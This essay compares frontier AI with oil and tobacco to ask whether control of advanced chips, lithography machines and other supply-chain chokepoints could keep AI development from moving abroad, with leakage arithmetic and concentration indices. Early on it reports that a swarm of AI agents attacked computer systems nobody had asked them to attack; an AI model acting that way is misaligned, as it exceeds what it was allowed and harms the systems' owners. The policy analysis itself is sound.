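# Can control of advanced chips keep frontier AI from relocating? A comparison with oil and tobacco

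## What would it mean for frontier AI to relocate?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies build them. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, covers the five largest developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one.

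If the United States restricted frontier AI development, the work might stop, or it might continue in another country under less careful owners, as parts of the oil and tobacco industries have. Relocation, or displacement, means that a restricted activity continues elsewhere.

Restriction of frontier AI has become more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeks an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until such an agreement exists, a slowdown in the democracies leaves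 everyone else free to continue. Amodei therefore also urged the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei has a commercial interest in this, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would go short of chips, but the worry behind his request is older than his essay. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that without strong controls frontier-scale training could shift overseas, as the making of solar panels and batteries did.

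### A move, a sale or a rival's gain

An industry can relocate in three ways, and only one of them looks like a removal.

Frontier AI could relocate if an existing firm moved its operations abroad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and the contractor Diamond Offshore sent one of its rigs, the Ocean Endeavor, to Egypt. Similarly, an American AI laboratory could move its staff and chips to a country with a less restrictive government.

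The assets may instead pass to a new owner. In March 2025, after years of spills, theft and lawsuits, Shell completed the sale of its onshore oil business in Nigeria to Renaissance, a consortium of mostly Nigerian companies. The wells stayed in place and kept pumping. In AI, the asset could be a data centre, a stock of chips or a finished model. A model is much easier to hand over than an oil field. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the files of the largest freely downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The original owner also keeps a copy, whether the model is sold or stolen.

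Finally, a rival elsewhere may expand to fill the gap without any contact between the two producers. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. If a well in New Mexico produces one barrel of oil less, the price rises slightly, and a producer elsewhere in the country or the world pumps perhaps half a barrel more. Nobody can observe that half-barrel, so economists estimate this kind of relocation with models of the whole market.

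A refusal to sell chips would not work equally well against all three kinds of relocation. It would most hurt a rival that has few chips and needs many. It would hurt a relocating firm only if the firm could not bring its hardware, and it would have little effect on a sale of machines already in place. Barnett argues that governments could track new chips leaving a few factories far more easily than they could find chips already sold.

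### How a frontier model is made

Developers need data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers combine these inputs. They first collect and clean a very large set of examples, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of these examples, and whenever it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called "weights". This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a great deal of human labour. Developers then build the model into a product, such as a chatbot,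 and keep updating it. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training consists of pre-training and post-training. Inference is running the finished model, such as when a user asks it to plan a trip. Training takes far more chips than running a single copy, which matters a great deal for relocation. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a single cluster of only a few can run it. A company that serves millions of users still needs an enormous number of chips, and recent "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more compute per question than earlier models. But a group that has the model's files and wants only one working copy needs very few chips. A chip shortage that keeps a newcomer from training a frontier model may therefore not keep it from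 running someone else's.

An AI chip is a processor built for this work. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end chips meant for data centres, not phones or laptops. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for computer graphics. Nvidia dominates GPUs, while Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and China's Huawei makes the Ascend. Because these chips differ in speed, they are commonly counted in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (a coarse, fast kind of arithmetic) that a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

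Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million by then. The unit is based on each chip's rated specifications and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with the same rating may train a model at quite different speeds.

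### The claim about chokepoints

Dozens of countries have oil, and more than a hundred grow tobacco. When one government restricts either, producers elsewhere already have what they need. The claim under test is that frontier AI is different because its inputs come from so few places that a handful of states could refuse them to anyone who tried to continue developing it elsewhere.

The claim depends on chokepoints, which are stages of production that users cannot avoid and that very few firms or states control. Both conditions are necessary, because a firm has no hold over its customers if they can do without its product or buy it from many other sellers.

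*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the case for chip controls by comparing chips with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one company. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The paper also argues that states would join a non-proliferation regime for AI partly to keep their access to chips.

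Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models because chips are physical objects. A government can keep a chip from a buyer, but the others are easy to copy and share. Large clusters of chips are also easy to spot, since they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, and officials can count them. In testimony for Anthropic to a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) went further, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China's Communist Party close the gap with the United States.

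Some proposals would turn the claim into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would allow members to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another and forbid sales to everyone else. Even among members, it would control equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could go on producing chips for many years. According to the notes, a real drawback is that non-members would also lose chips they might have put to harmless use, and a limitation is that China is already developing its own chip industry.

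There are reasons to doubt that controlling chips can keep frontier AI in place. Clark told the House committee that the American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that 90% of the most advanced chips now came from outside the United States. So the industry that is supposed to hold AI in place has itself moved, though this took decades and willing governments. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) favour using chips to govern AI, but they acknowledge in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that better methods and better hardware keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires. They reply that the very best models will still come from whoever has the most compute, as long as more compute keeps improving models. That is reassuring if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but much less so if it lies in reaching some fixed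 level of ability, because latecomers with fewer chips will reach that level too.

A count of manufacturers, as in the nuclear comparison, is a rough measure of concentration because it counts large and small firms equally. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index accounts for size by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares, in percent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small, equal firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

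The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Eleven equal firms would score about 910, but if one held 90% of the market and the others 1% each, the score would be 8,110. For export controls, calculating the index by country is often better. Five equal firms score 2,000, but if all five are subject to one government, the score by country is 10,000. The index does not measure how long a newcomer would need to enter the market, or whether buyers could switch to something else.

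### How much of a cut leaks away

Concentration matters here because it affects leakage, the share of restricting countries' output cuts that other countries offset by producing more. If restricting countries cut 100 units and others add 60, leakage is 60%. A short derivation shows what leakage depends on.

Suppose the world produces and consumes a quantity Q at a price p. Producers outside the restricting countries ("outsiders") supply a share s of Q. Their supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. The size of the demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases for the same price rise. The restricting countries produce whatever their governments allow, regardless of price.

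Now those governments take a small amount off the market, and the price rises by a small step, dp. Outsiders produce more, by ε × sQ × dp/p. Buyers purchase less, by η × Q × dp/p. The market balances again when the two responses add up to the cut. Leakage is the outsiders' part of that total, and since Q × dp/p appears in every term, it cancels:

L = sε / (sε + η)

Prest and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the remaining producers in the restricting countries respond to price as well. With their output fixed, it reduces to this one. (Readers who consult the original should know that it uses the two Greek letters the other way round.)

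In an invented example, outsiders hold 90% of supply, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.3. Then sε is 0.45, and leakage is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. A cut worth 1% of world supply raises the price by about 1.3%, outsiders replace 0.6 percentage points of that supply, and consumption falls by the other 0.4. If outsiders hold only 5% of supply and the elasticities stay the same, sε is 0.025 and leakage is 0.025/0.325, or about 8%.

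The claim about AI follows the same reasoning. Oil is near the first figure (Prest and colleagues find that a cut in oil supply keeps roughly 40 to 50 percent of its gross effect on emissions), and AI chips are supposedly near the second. But a small outside share is not enough to keep leakage low. Outsiders have a stronger incentive to expand in the concentrated market, where the same 1% cut raises the price by about 3.1%, more than twice as much as before. If they still hold 5% but expand ten times as readily, with ε = 5, leakage climbs back to 45%. The argument for chokepoints therefore needs outsiders who are both small and slow to grow, and their speed is harder to establish than their size.

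Leakage counts units regardless of who produces them. For oil, Prest and colleagues adjust for this by weighting each replacement barrel by its emissions. Their equation implies that a cut stops reducing emissions once a replacement barrel emits 1/L times as much as the original, where L is the leakage rate. That factor is about 1.7 at 60% leakage and 13 at 8%. Carelessness in AI can't be measured as neatly as emissions, but the same arithmetic applies. If leakage is low, the new owners would have to be much more careless than the original ones before a restriction backfired. Even low leakage may be too much, though, if it is enough for one dangerous model.

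The formula assumes small changes, one competitive market with a single world price, and fixed elasticities. Prest and colleagues assume only that supply and demand respond smoothly to price and in the expected directions, which is less strict than perfect competition, but a sole supplier that sets its own price does not easily fit even that assumption. AI chips fit none of the formula's assumptions well. A ban on frontier training would be a large change, and export licences already split the market into buyers who may have the best chips and buyers who may not. The assumption of fixed elasticities is probably the weakest, because a country that can add almost nothing to the world's supply of AI chips this year can start building factories to supply more later.

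## Why have oil and tobacco been able to move?

Leakage stays low only while producers outside a restriction are both small and slow to grow, and in oil they are neither. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Where our oil comes from*, 98 countries produced crude oil in 2022. A new producer needs a deposit, capital, a rig and people who know how to drill, and it can hire or borrow everything but the deposit from abroad. Growing tobacco requires even less, since a farmer can plant and sell a crop within a year.

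### Where the oil is and who pumps it

Proven reserves are oil in known fields that companies can extract profitably with current methods at roughly current prices. The world had 1.573 trillion barrels at the end of 2025, according to BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026), a news item on the annual bulletin of OPEC, the oil exporters' group that coordinates its members' output. That is about fifty years of production at the 2025 rate. The table compares each country's share of reserves, from Shafaq News' *Iraq ranks fourth globally in proven oil reserves, OPEC data shows* (2026), with its share of crude output, from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

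| Country | Share of proven reserves | Share of crude output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 19.4% | 1.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Iran | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Iraq | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Kuwait | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Russia | 5.1% | 11.8% |
| United States | 2.9% | 15.8% |

The reserve figures may be unreliable because governments report their own. According to BB.LV, the latest bulletin shows that the UAE's reserves rose by 7 billion barrels in a year and Iraq's fell by 5 billion. The shares in the table have therefore already shifted a little. The figures also depend on what counts as oil. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes that Canada officially ranks fourth in the world because of its oil sands, most of which OPEC leaves out.

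Still, the mismatch between the columns is too large for bookkeeping to explain. The United States has a small share of the reserves but pumps more than any other country, because its shale companies keep drilling new wells as the old ones decline. Venezuela has the largest reserves but produces little. Among countries that have oil, production depends on investment and competence, which can change within a few years. Guyana went from almost nothing in 2019 to 716,000 barrels a day in 2025. Over the ten years to 2025, the United States added more than 4 million barrels a day of crude, nearly as much as Iraq's total output.

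The Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index for crude oil production, calculated by country from the Energy Institute's figures, is about 720, or about 850 including natural gas liquids (light fuels such as propane that come up with gas). Both values are below 1,000, the threshold for moderate concentration. The index for reserves is higher, at roughly 1,100.

One could object that OPEC's members do not act separately. They held 79% of proven reserves in 2024, according to S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate despite capex fears* (2025). Treating them as a single seller raises the 2025 index for crude to about 1,750, just short of "highly concentrated". But they are sovereign states that can leave OPEC, as the UAE did on 1 May 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026).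 With the UAE outside the group, the same calculation gives about 1,500.

### How much of an oil cut comes back

Norway is a good test case for supply-side leakage because it produces about 2% of the world's oil and its government cares about emissions. In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014) asked what would happen if Norway pumped less oil.

They built a model of the world markets for oil, coal and gas, set it to match 2011, and removed a small amount of Norwegian oil. Based on a review of earlier research, they assumed that in the long run a 1% rise in the oil price cuts oil use by 0.5% and raises supply from producers outside OPEC by 0.5%. In their main case, OPEC acts strategically, choosing the output that earns it the most. As a check, they ran a version in which OPEC takes the price as given, like everyone else.

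In the version with a competitive OPEC, other producers replace 51% of the oil Norway withdraws. The simple leakage formula gives almost the same result. With outsiders at 98% of supply and both elasticities at 0.5, leakage is 0.49/0.99, or 49%. A strategic OPEC raises the figure to 55%, because Norway's withdrawal leaves OPEC with more customers and supplying some of them is profitable.

The cut in emissions is smaller than that 55% suggests. For each tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway leaves in the ground, other oil adds back 0.55 tonnes, and coal and gas add another 0.09 as some users switch fuels. Norway avoids 0.03 tonnes by not running its platforms, but foreign producers emit an extra 0.04 running theirs. The net cut is about 0.35 tonnes. The newer estimate by Prest and colleagues, at 40 to 50 percent, is somewhat more favourable. Both estimates depend on elasticities that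 economists infer from past price movements, and Fæhn and colleagues warn that their result is sensitive to these and to how OPEC behaves. Their figures are also for the long run, and leakage is probably lower in the first year or two, before anyone can open a new field.

Fæhn and colleagues conclude that if Norway wants to cut global emissions by a given amount through domestic action, about two thirds of the cut should come from pumping less oil. Some of its ageing fields make so little money, or lose so much, that closing them is cheap even after accounting for leakage. A restriction that leaks can still be worthwhile when each barrel adds to the harm.

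The economist Bård Harstad has proposed a way to prevent leakage altogether. The restricting countries could buy the foreign deposits that would otherwise fill the gap and leave them unused. In practice, the owners know more about their deposits than the buyers do, and contracts and bargaining can fail. But the proposal shows that to stop oil from relocating, a government has to deal with everyone who owns a marginal oil field.

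### What happened to one Nigerian field

Shell had sold other Nigerian fields before its deal with Renaissance. In January 2021 Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold their stakes in OML 17, a licence block in the Niger Delta, to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, a private Nigerian company. Shell's local unit reported a total payment of $533 million, according to Energy Voice.

*Transferred Emissions*, a study by Malek, Baxter and colleagues for the Environmental Defense Fund, tracked flaring at Umuechem, one of the fields in the block. Flaring is the burning of gas that comes up with the oil and that the operator does not capture. Satellites can detect flares in infrared at night, so the researchers did not have to rely on what either owner published. They found almost no routine flaring from 2013 until the sale, and about 4.1 million cubic feet a week afterwards. The sellers all had targets for flaring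 and for net zero emissions. The buyer had neither, and it aimed to triple output.

The rise lasted beyond those first months. Flaring across the whole block grew sevenfold between 2020 and 2024, according to a Climate Home News report reposted on the website Little Bunker (2026). A community leader told the reporter that flares used to appear occasionally but now appeared several times a week. The operator, Heirs Energies, says it has turned an underperforming asset into a success.

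Both accounts may be true. Gas comes up with oil, so an operator that pumps more oil will have more gas to burn unless it invests in capturing it. If the field was pumping little before the sale, the earlier flaring record partly reflects that low production. Malek and colleagues chose Umuechem partly because the skies there were clear enough for satellites, and they do not present it as typical. In one of their two Texan cases, flaring was high under the old owner and stayed high under the new one, while flaring in the surrounding basin fell by 38%.

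In the other Texan case, the buyer neglected inactive wells, which leak methane until somebody plugs them. Apache sold some 2,100 wells to a small company called Slant, and 859 of them were already inactive. At its usual pace, Slant would need more than 120 years to plug them, whereas Apache was on course to take about nine years to plug the roughly 1,500 inactive wells it kept.

The choice of which assets to sell can also skew comparisons of emissions between listed and private owners. Gail Anderson of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie pointed out in Anchorage Daily News' *Big Oil is selling off its polluting assets with unintended consequences* (2023) that Nigerian operations already emitted more per barrel than average because of old equipment, flaring and theft. High emissions are a reason to sell, so the private owners would look worse even if they ran every field exactly as the sellers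 had.

The Umuechem sale matters for relocation because the buyer had to obtain so little. The reservoir, wells and pipelines were already in place, so the buyer needed only money, a government's consent and a crew. No supplier in another country could have stopped it. Such sales are common. Malek and colleagues counted 886 deals between 2017 and 2021 that moved oil and gas assets from listed companies to private ones, and 541 that moved them the other way. Private companies publish less, so outsiders often can't tell what happens to the assets after a sale.

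### How sanctioned oil finds buyers

Oil is fungible, meaning a refinery can replace one barrel with another of similar grade, whatever its origin. This makes it hard to shut one producer out of the market. If some buyers refuse Russian oil and buy Saudi or American oil instead, the customers they displace can buy the Russian oil at a discount.

That is roughly what happened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Europe, which had been the main buyer of Russian crude, stopped buying most of it. India, which had bought very little, was soon getting more than a third of its crude imports from Russia. Russian crude output fell from 10.5 million barrels a day in 2021 to 10.2 million in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and part of that decline came from cuts that Russia had agreed with OPEC.

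The oil travels in the shadow fleet, hundreds of mostly old tankers. An obscure company buys a ship near the end of its working life, registers it in a country with loose oversight, and insures it outside the usual Western market, if at all. A tanker carrying Iranian crude may switch off or falsify its position signal, meet a second tanker off Malaysia and pump the cargo across. The oil then gets new papers listing it as Malaysian. In some recent years, China's customs have recorded well over a million barrels a day of crude from Malaysia, more than twice what Malaysia produces.

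Iran's figures are a better guide than Russia's to how much this costs a producer. The United States reimposed its oil sanctions in 2018, and by 2019, before the pandemic, Iranian crude output had fallen by a third from its 2017 level. By 2025 it had recovered to 4.4 million barrels a day, within about 1% of its 2017 level. Looser American enforcement after 2020 probably helped, and so did practice, as shippers, middlemen and small Chinese refineries got used to the trade. The sanctions cut production for several years and still make Iran accept a lower price, but they did not keep its oil off the market permanently.

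### A crop that moves and a factory that fits in a barn

More than 120 countries grow tobacco. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), China grew a little under 40% of the 2022 harvest, India about 13%, Brazil about 12%, and Indonesia and the United States around 4% each. The concentration index by country is about 1,800, which is much higher than for oil and at the threshold for "highly concentrated".

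Yet tobacco growing has moved more easily than oil production. Tobacco's high score on the index is mostly due to China, which grows leaf mainly for its own state monopoly, which in turn sells mainly to Chinese smokers. Excluding China, the index is roughly 1,000. More importantly, past market shares are a poor guide to who could grow tobacco next year. The plant tolerates many climates, and a farmer needs only seed, fertiliser, labour and a barn for curing the leaves. Leaf merchants often lend growers the money for these in return for the crop.

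In the early 1960s, American farmers grew about a quarter of the world's tobacco. For decades the federal government limited how much each farm could sell, in order to hold up the price. Cigarette makers, including American ones, increasingly bought cheaper leaf from Brazil and southern Africa, and Brazil became the largest exporter in the 1990s. American growers had lost most of their business by the time Congress abolished the quotas in 2004, and their crop is now about a fifth of what it was at its height. This shift of production abroad, known as leakage, does not explain the whole decline, because cigarette sales in the United States were also falling.

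Zimbabwe shows how quickly tobacco growing can leave a country and return. Its farmers sold about 237 million kilograms of tobacco in 2000. The government then seized the large commercial farms, and by 2008 the crop had fallen below 50 million kilograms. Merchants turned to Brazil, Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique. In 2023 Zimbabwe grew nearly 300 million kilograms, a record at the time, much of it on small plots whose owners had never grown tobacco before the seizures.

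Manufacturing is not much harder. A cigarette factory needs cut leaf, paper, filters, glue, electricity and a machine that rolls a long tube and cuts it up. The Molins Mark 8, a decades-old British machine still sold second-hand, makes about 2,000 cigarettes a minute. In a sixteen-hour day, it can make 1.9 million, or 96,000 packs. Criminal groups in Europe set up such lines in barns and warehouses, and in 2020 Spanish police found a factory four metres underground, beneath a stable near Málaga. If a government closes a legal factory, somebody else very likely has the equipment to replace it.

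### The narrow points in both industries

Oil and cigarettes have narrow places of their own, but these did not keep either industry from relocating.

The most famous oil chokepoint is the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. According to the World Economic Forum, 34% of the world's crude oil trade went through it in 2025. Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain send most of their exports that way, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE have some routes around it. According to the Energy Institute, shipping through the strait effectively stopped in late February 2026 after war broke out in the Middle East, which cut off Persian Gulf exports.

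Closing a strait can block oil exporters more effectively than any sanctions regime has. But it blocks allies and adversaries alike, and about two thirds of the trade takes other routes. A closure also gives producers in places like Texas and Guyana a reason to pump more. And the governments that might want to restrict oil for the sake of the climate, such as Norway's, don't control the strait.

OPEC had a stronger position in 1973, when it supplied half the world's oil and its members cut off the United States, Japan and several other large customers. By 1980 the price, adjusted for inflation, was ten times what it had been at the start of the 1970s. OPEC's members had enormous power for some years, but the high prices that resulted gave others a reason to find ways around them. Growth in world consumption slowed from 7.8% a year to 2.2%, and consumption then fell after the second price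 shock of 1979. High prices also made it profitable to drill in harder places, such as the North Sea and Alaska. OPEC's share of world oil was down to 34% in 2025.

Insurance looked more promising, because the countries that wanted to punish Russia did control it. A group of mutual insurers, mostly based in Europe and centred on London, covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage against spills and other liabilities. In December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners barred their companies from insuring or carrying Russian crude unless it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia responded by using its own insurers and the shadow fleet. Tankers can sail without insurance, so a determined exporter could always do without Western cover.

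It is unclear how much a harder embargo would have achieved, since the G7 governments never tried to stop Russia's oil exports. They had a chokepoint of sorts, but they set a price cap instead of closing it because they feared that losing those exports would raise petrol prices at home.

Expertise is the remaining candidate for a chokepoint in oil. A few Western contractors supply much of the world's advanced drilling technology. When Halliburton and Baker Hughes left Russia in 2022, they sold their businesses there to local managers, and Russian output barely changed. Russia had a century of experience and many engineers. Venezuela fits the chokepoint argument better, because its heavy oil needs imported thinners and skilled contractors, and its crude output fell from 2.7 million barrels a day in 2015 to 0.6 million in 2020. However, output had already fallen 43% by 2018, before the United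 States sanctioned the state oil company in January 2019, and mismanagement caused much of the decline. Even this collapse did little to reduce the world's oil supply. Between 2015 and 2019, Venezuela's crude output fell by 1.8 million barrels a day, while US output rose by 2.9 million.

Cigarettes have a less well-known chokepoint. Nearly all filters consist of acetate tow, a bundle of fine fibres made from wood pulp. Only a handful of companies produce it, including Celanese and Eastman in the United States and Daicel in Japan. An illegal factory can get tobacco leaf from almost anywhere, but it has to get its tow, directly or through middlemen, from one of these companies.

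The governments that negotiated the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a 2012 treaty, did not put controls on tow, but they called for research into whether tobacco products depend on any "key inputs" that officials can identify and governments could effectively control. These criteria are close to the definition of a chokepoint, with the useful extra condition that controls be enforceable.

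Acetate tow meets part of the test, since officials can identify it and few companies make it. It is less clearly essential, because people smoked unfiltered cigarettes for decades, many still do, and manufacturers can make filters from paper. Enforcement would also be awkward, because a filter contains little more than a tenth of a gram of tow, so one stolen or diverted tonne is enough for several million cigarettes.

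Better enforcement might still hinder smuggling, but it would not prevent lawful relocation, because the treaty concerns illicit trade and a licensed factory in another country can buy tow legally. The United States, Japan and the other producing countries could use tow against the industry as a whole only by refusing to sell it to legal cigarette makers abroad while their own citizens continued to smoke, and none of them has shown any interest in doing that.

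## How concentrated is the making of AI chips?

An AI chip depends on at least five inputs that few companies supply: design software, lithography machines, a foundry, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Frontier developers train only on chips made with all five, although less advanced chips can be made without the newest lithography machines. A cigarette has one such input, the fibre in its filter, and smokers can do without it.

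*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia's B300, one of the most powerful chips on sale in 2025, illustrates which companies handle each stage.

### From a design in California to a finished chip

The B300 has about 208 billion transistors, too many to place by hand, so Nvidia's engineers rely on design software. The historian Chris Miller told the investment firm William Blair that three companies based in the United States make most of that software. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the American share at 96%, using data from about 2021. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. American companies have 52% of that market, and Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, has another 43%.

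By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. About half were Nvidia's, and they supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google was second and is growing fast. Broadcom, its partner on the TPU, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon and AMD are also American. Huawei, the only foreign company among the five, accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025.

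Design may still be the hardest stage for a government to keep control of. Lin notes that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design logic chips, which process data rather than store it. Lin adds that software and licensed circuit designs are much easier to move across a border than machines.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. TSMC's factory, or "fab", starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It deposits a film on the wafer and coats the film with a chemical that reacts to light. It then projects part of the circuit pattern onto the coating, etches away the unwanted material and cleans the wafer. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into separate pieces of silicon, or "dies".

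Each of these steps needs its own machines, and few countries make them. In Lin's data, American companies sell 91% of the tools that deposit films using plasma, and two Japanese companies sell 96% of the tools that coat wafers for advanced lithography. Japan supplies 53% of advanced photomasks, which carry the circuit pattern, and the United States supplies 40%. Japan also has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but that share matters less because these are fairly simple machines and five other countries, including China, already make them.

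TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank on national security. It makes most of them in Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona now produces 4-nanometre chips, the B300's generation, and the company plans five more there. (The nanometre figure is only a label for a generation of technology. It stopped matching the size of anything on the chip years ago.)

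A fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data, so the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. HBM stacks ordinary memory dies to move far more data at once. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes the rest, roughly a fifth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 memory accounted for about two thirds of what the four big American designers spent on components.

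The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which packages them with the logic dies. Its process, CoWoS, places both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS.

### How an EUV machine works

TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. The reason for using such awkward light is in a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

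smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the chipmaker's process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the limit is about 10 nanometres with an NA of 0.33 and about 6 nanometres with the 0.55 NA of ASML's newest machines.

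A chipmaker can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by printing one layer in several passes. This technique, called multipatterning, can make chips as advanced as the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC began producing in 2018, but every extra pass takes time and adds a risk of ruining the wafer.

According to ASML, its machines make EUV light by shooting droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machines do this 50,000 times a second, or 60,000 in the latest version.

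Nearly every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A single layer would reflect only about 1% of the light, so the optics company Zeiss builds each mirror from a hundred or so layers, spaced so that their reflections add up. The mirrors must also be so smooth that, according to ASML, one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre.

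Even these mirrors lose roughly 30% of the light at each reflection. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so the source has to be very bright. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, the source in the company's 2010 prototype delivered one watt. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, the speed at which the machine began to make commercial sense.

### Why only ASML sells one

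ASML never had the basic physics of EUV to itself. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, and American national laboratories worked on the idea before ASML did. According to Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, the company's own history of the project, ASML started its programme in 1997. Its head of technology once predicted volume production by 2006, but that year ASML shipped only prototypes, to two research centres. It delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and the first product containing EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. ASML had every reason to flatter itself in this history, but the account openly describes the delays and a conference where customers "practically crucified" the team over the weak light source.

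ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, could not turn EUV into a machine that made money for its users, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML succeeded partly because Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to fund five years of its EUV research and bought stakes in the company. They also gave ASML working fabs to learn in, and TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". Many faults appear only when a fab runs wafers through the machine day after day, and engineers then have to find out whether the machine, the mask or the chemicals caused them.

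A new competitor would need parts as well as customers. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 components, according to the laser maker TRUMPF, which supplies one of the most important. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, and that subsidiary works only for ASML. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that developed the light source. ASML's contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The company has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but many of them have nothing to do with EUV.

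ASML's monopoly rests mostly on two decades of adjustments that nobody wrote down in one place, and on suppliers it has tied to itself. A company that can buy ASML's machine has no reason to spend ten years helping a rival improve a worse one. China can't buy the machine, so it is trying to develop an alternative.

### The concentration index, stage by stage

The table applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country, as for oil and tobacco. Each supplier counts towards the country where it has its headquarters.

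| Product | Approximate shares by country | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands 100% | 10,000 |
| AI chip designs | United States 94%, China 6% | 8,900 |
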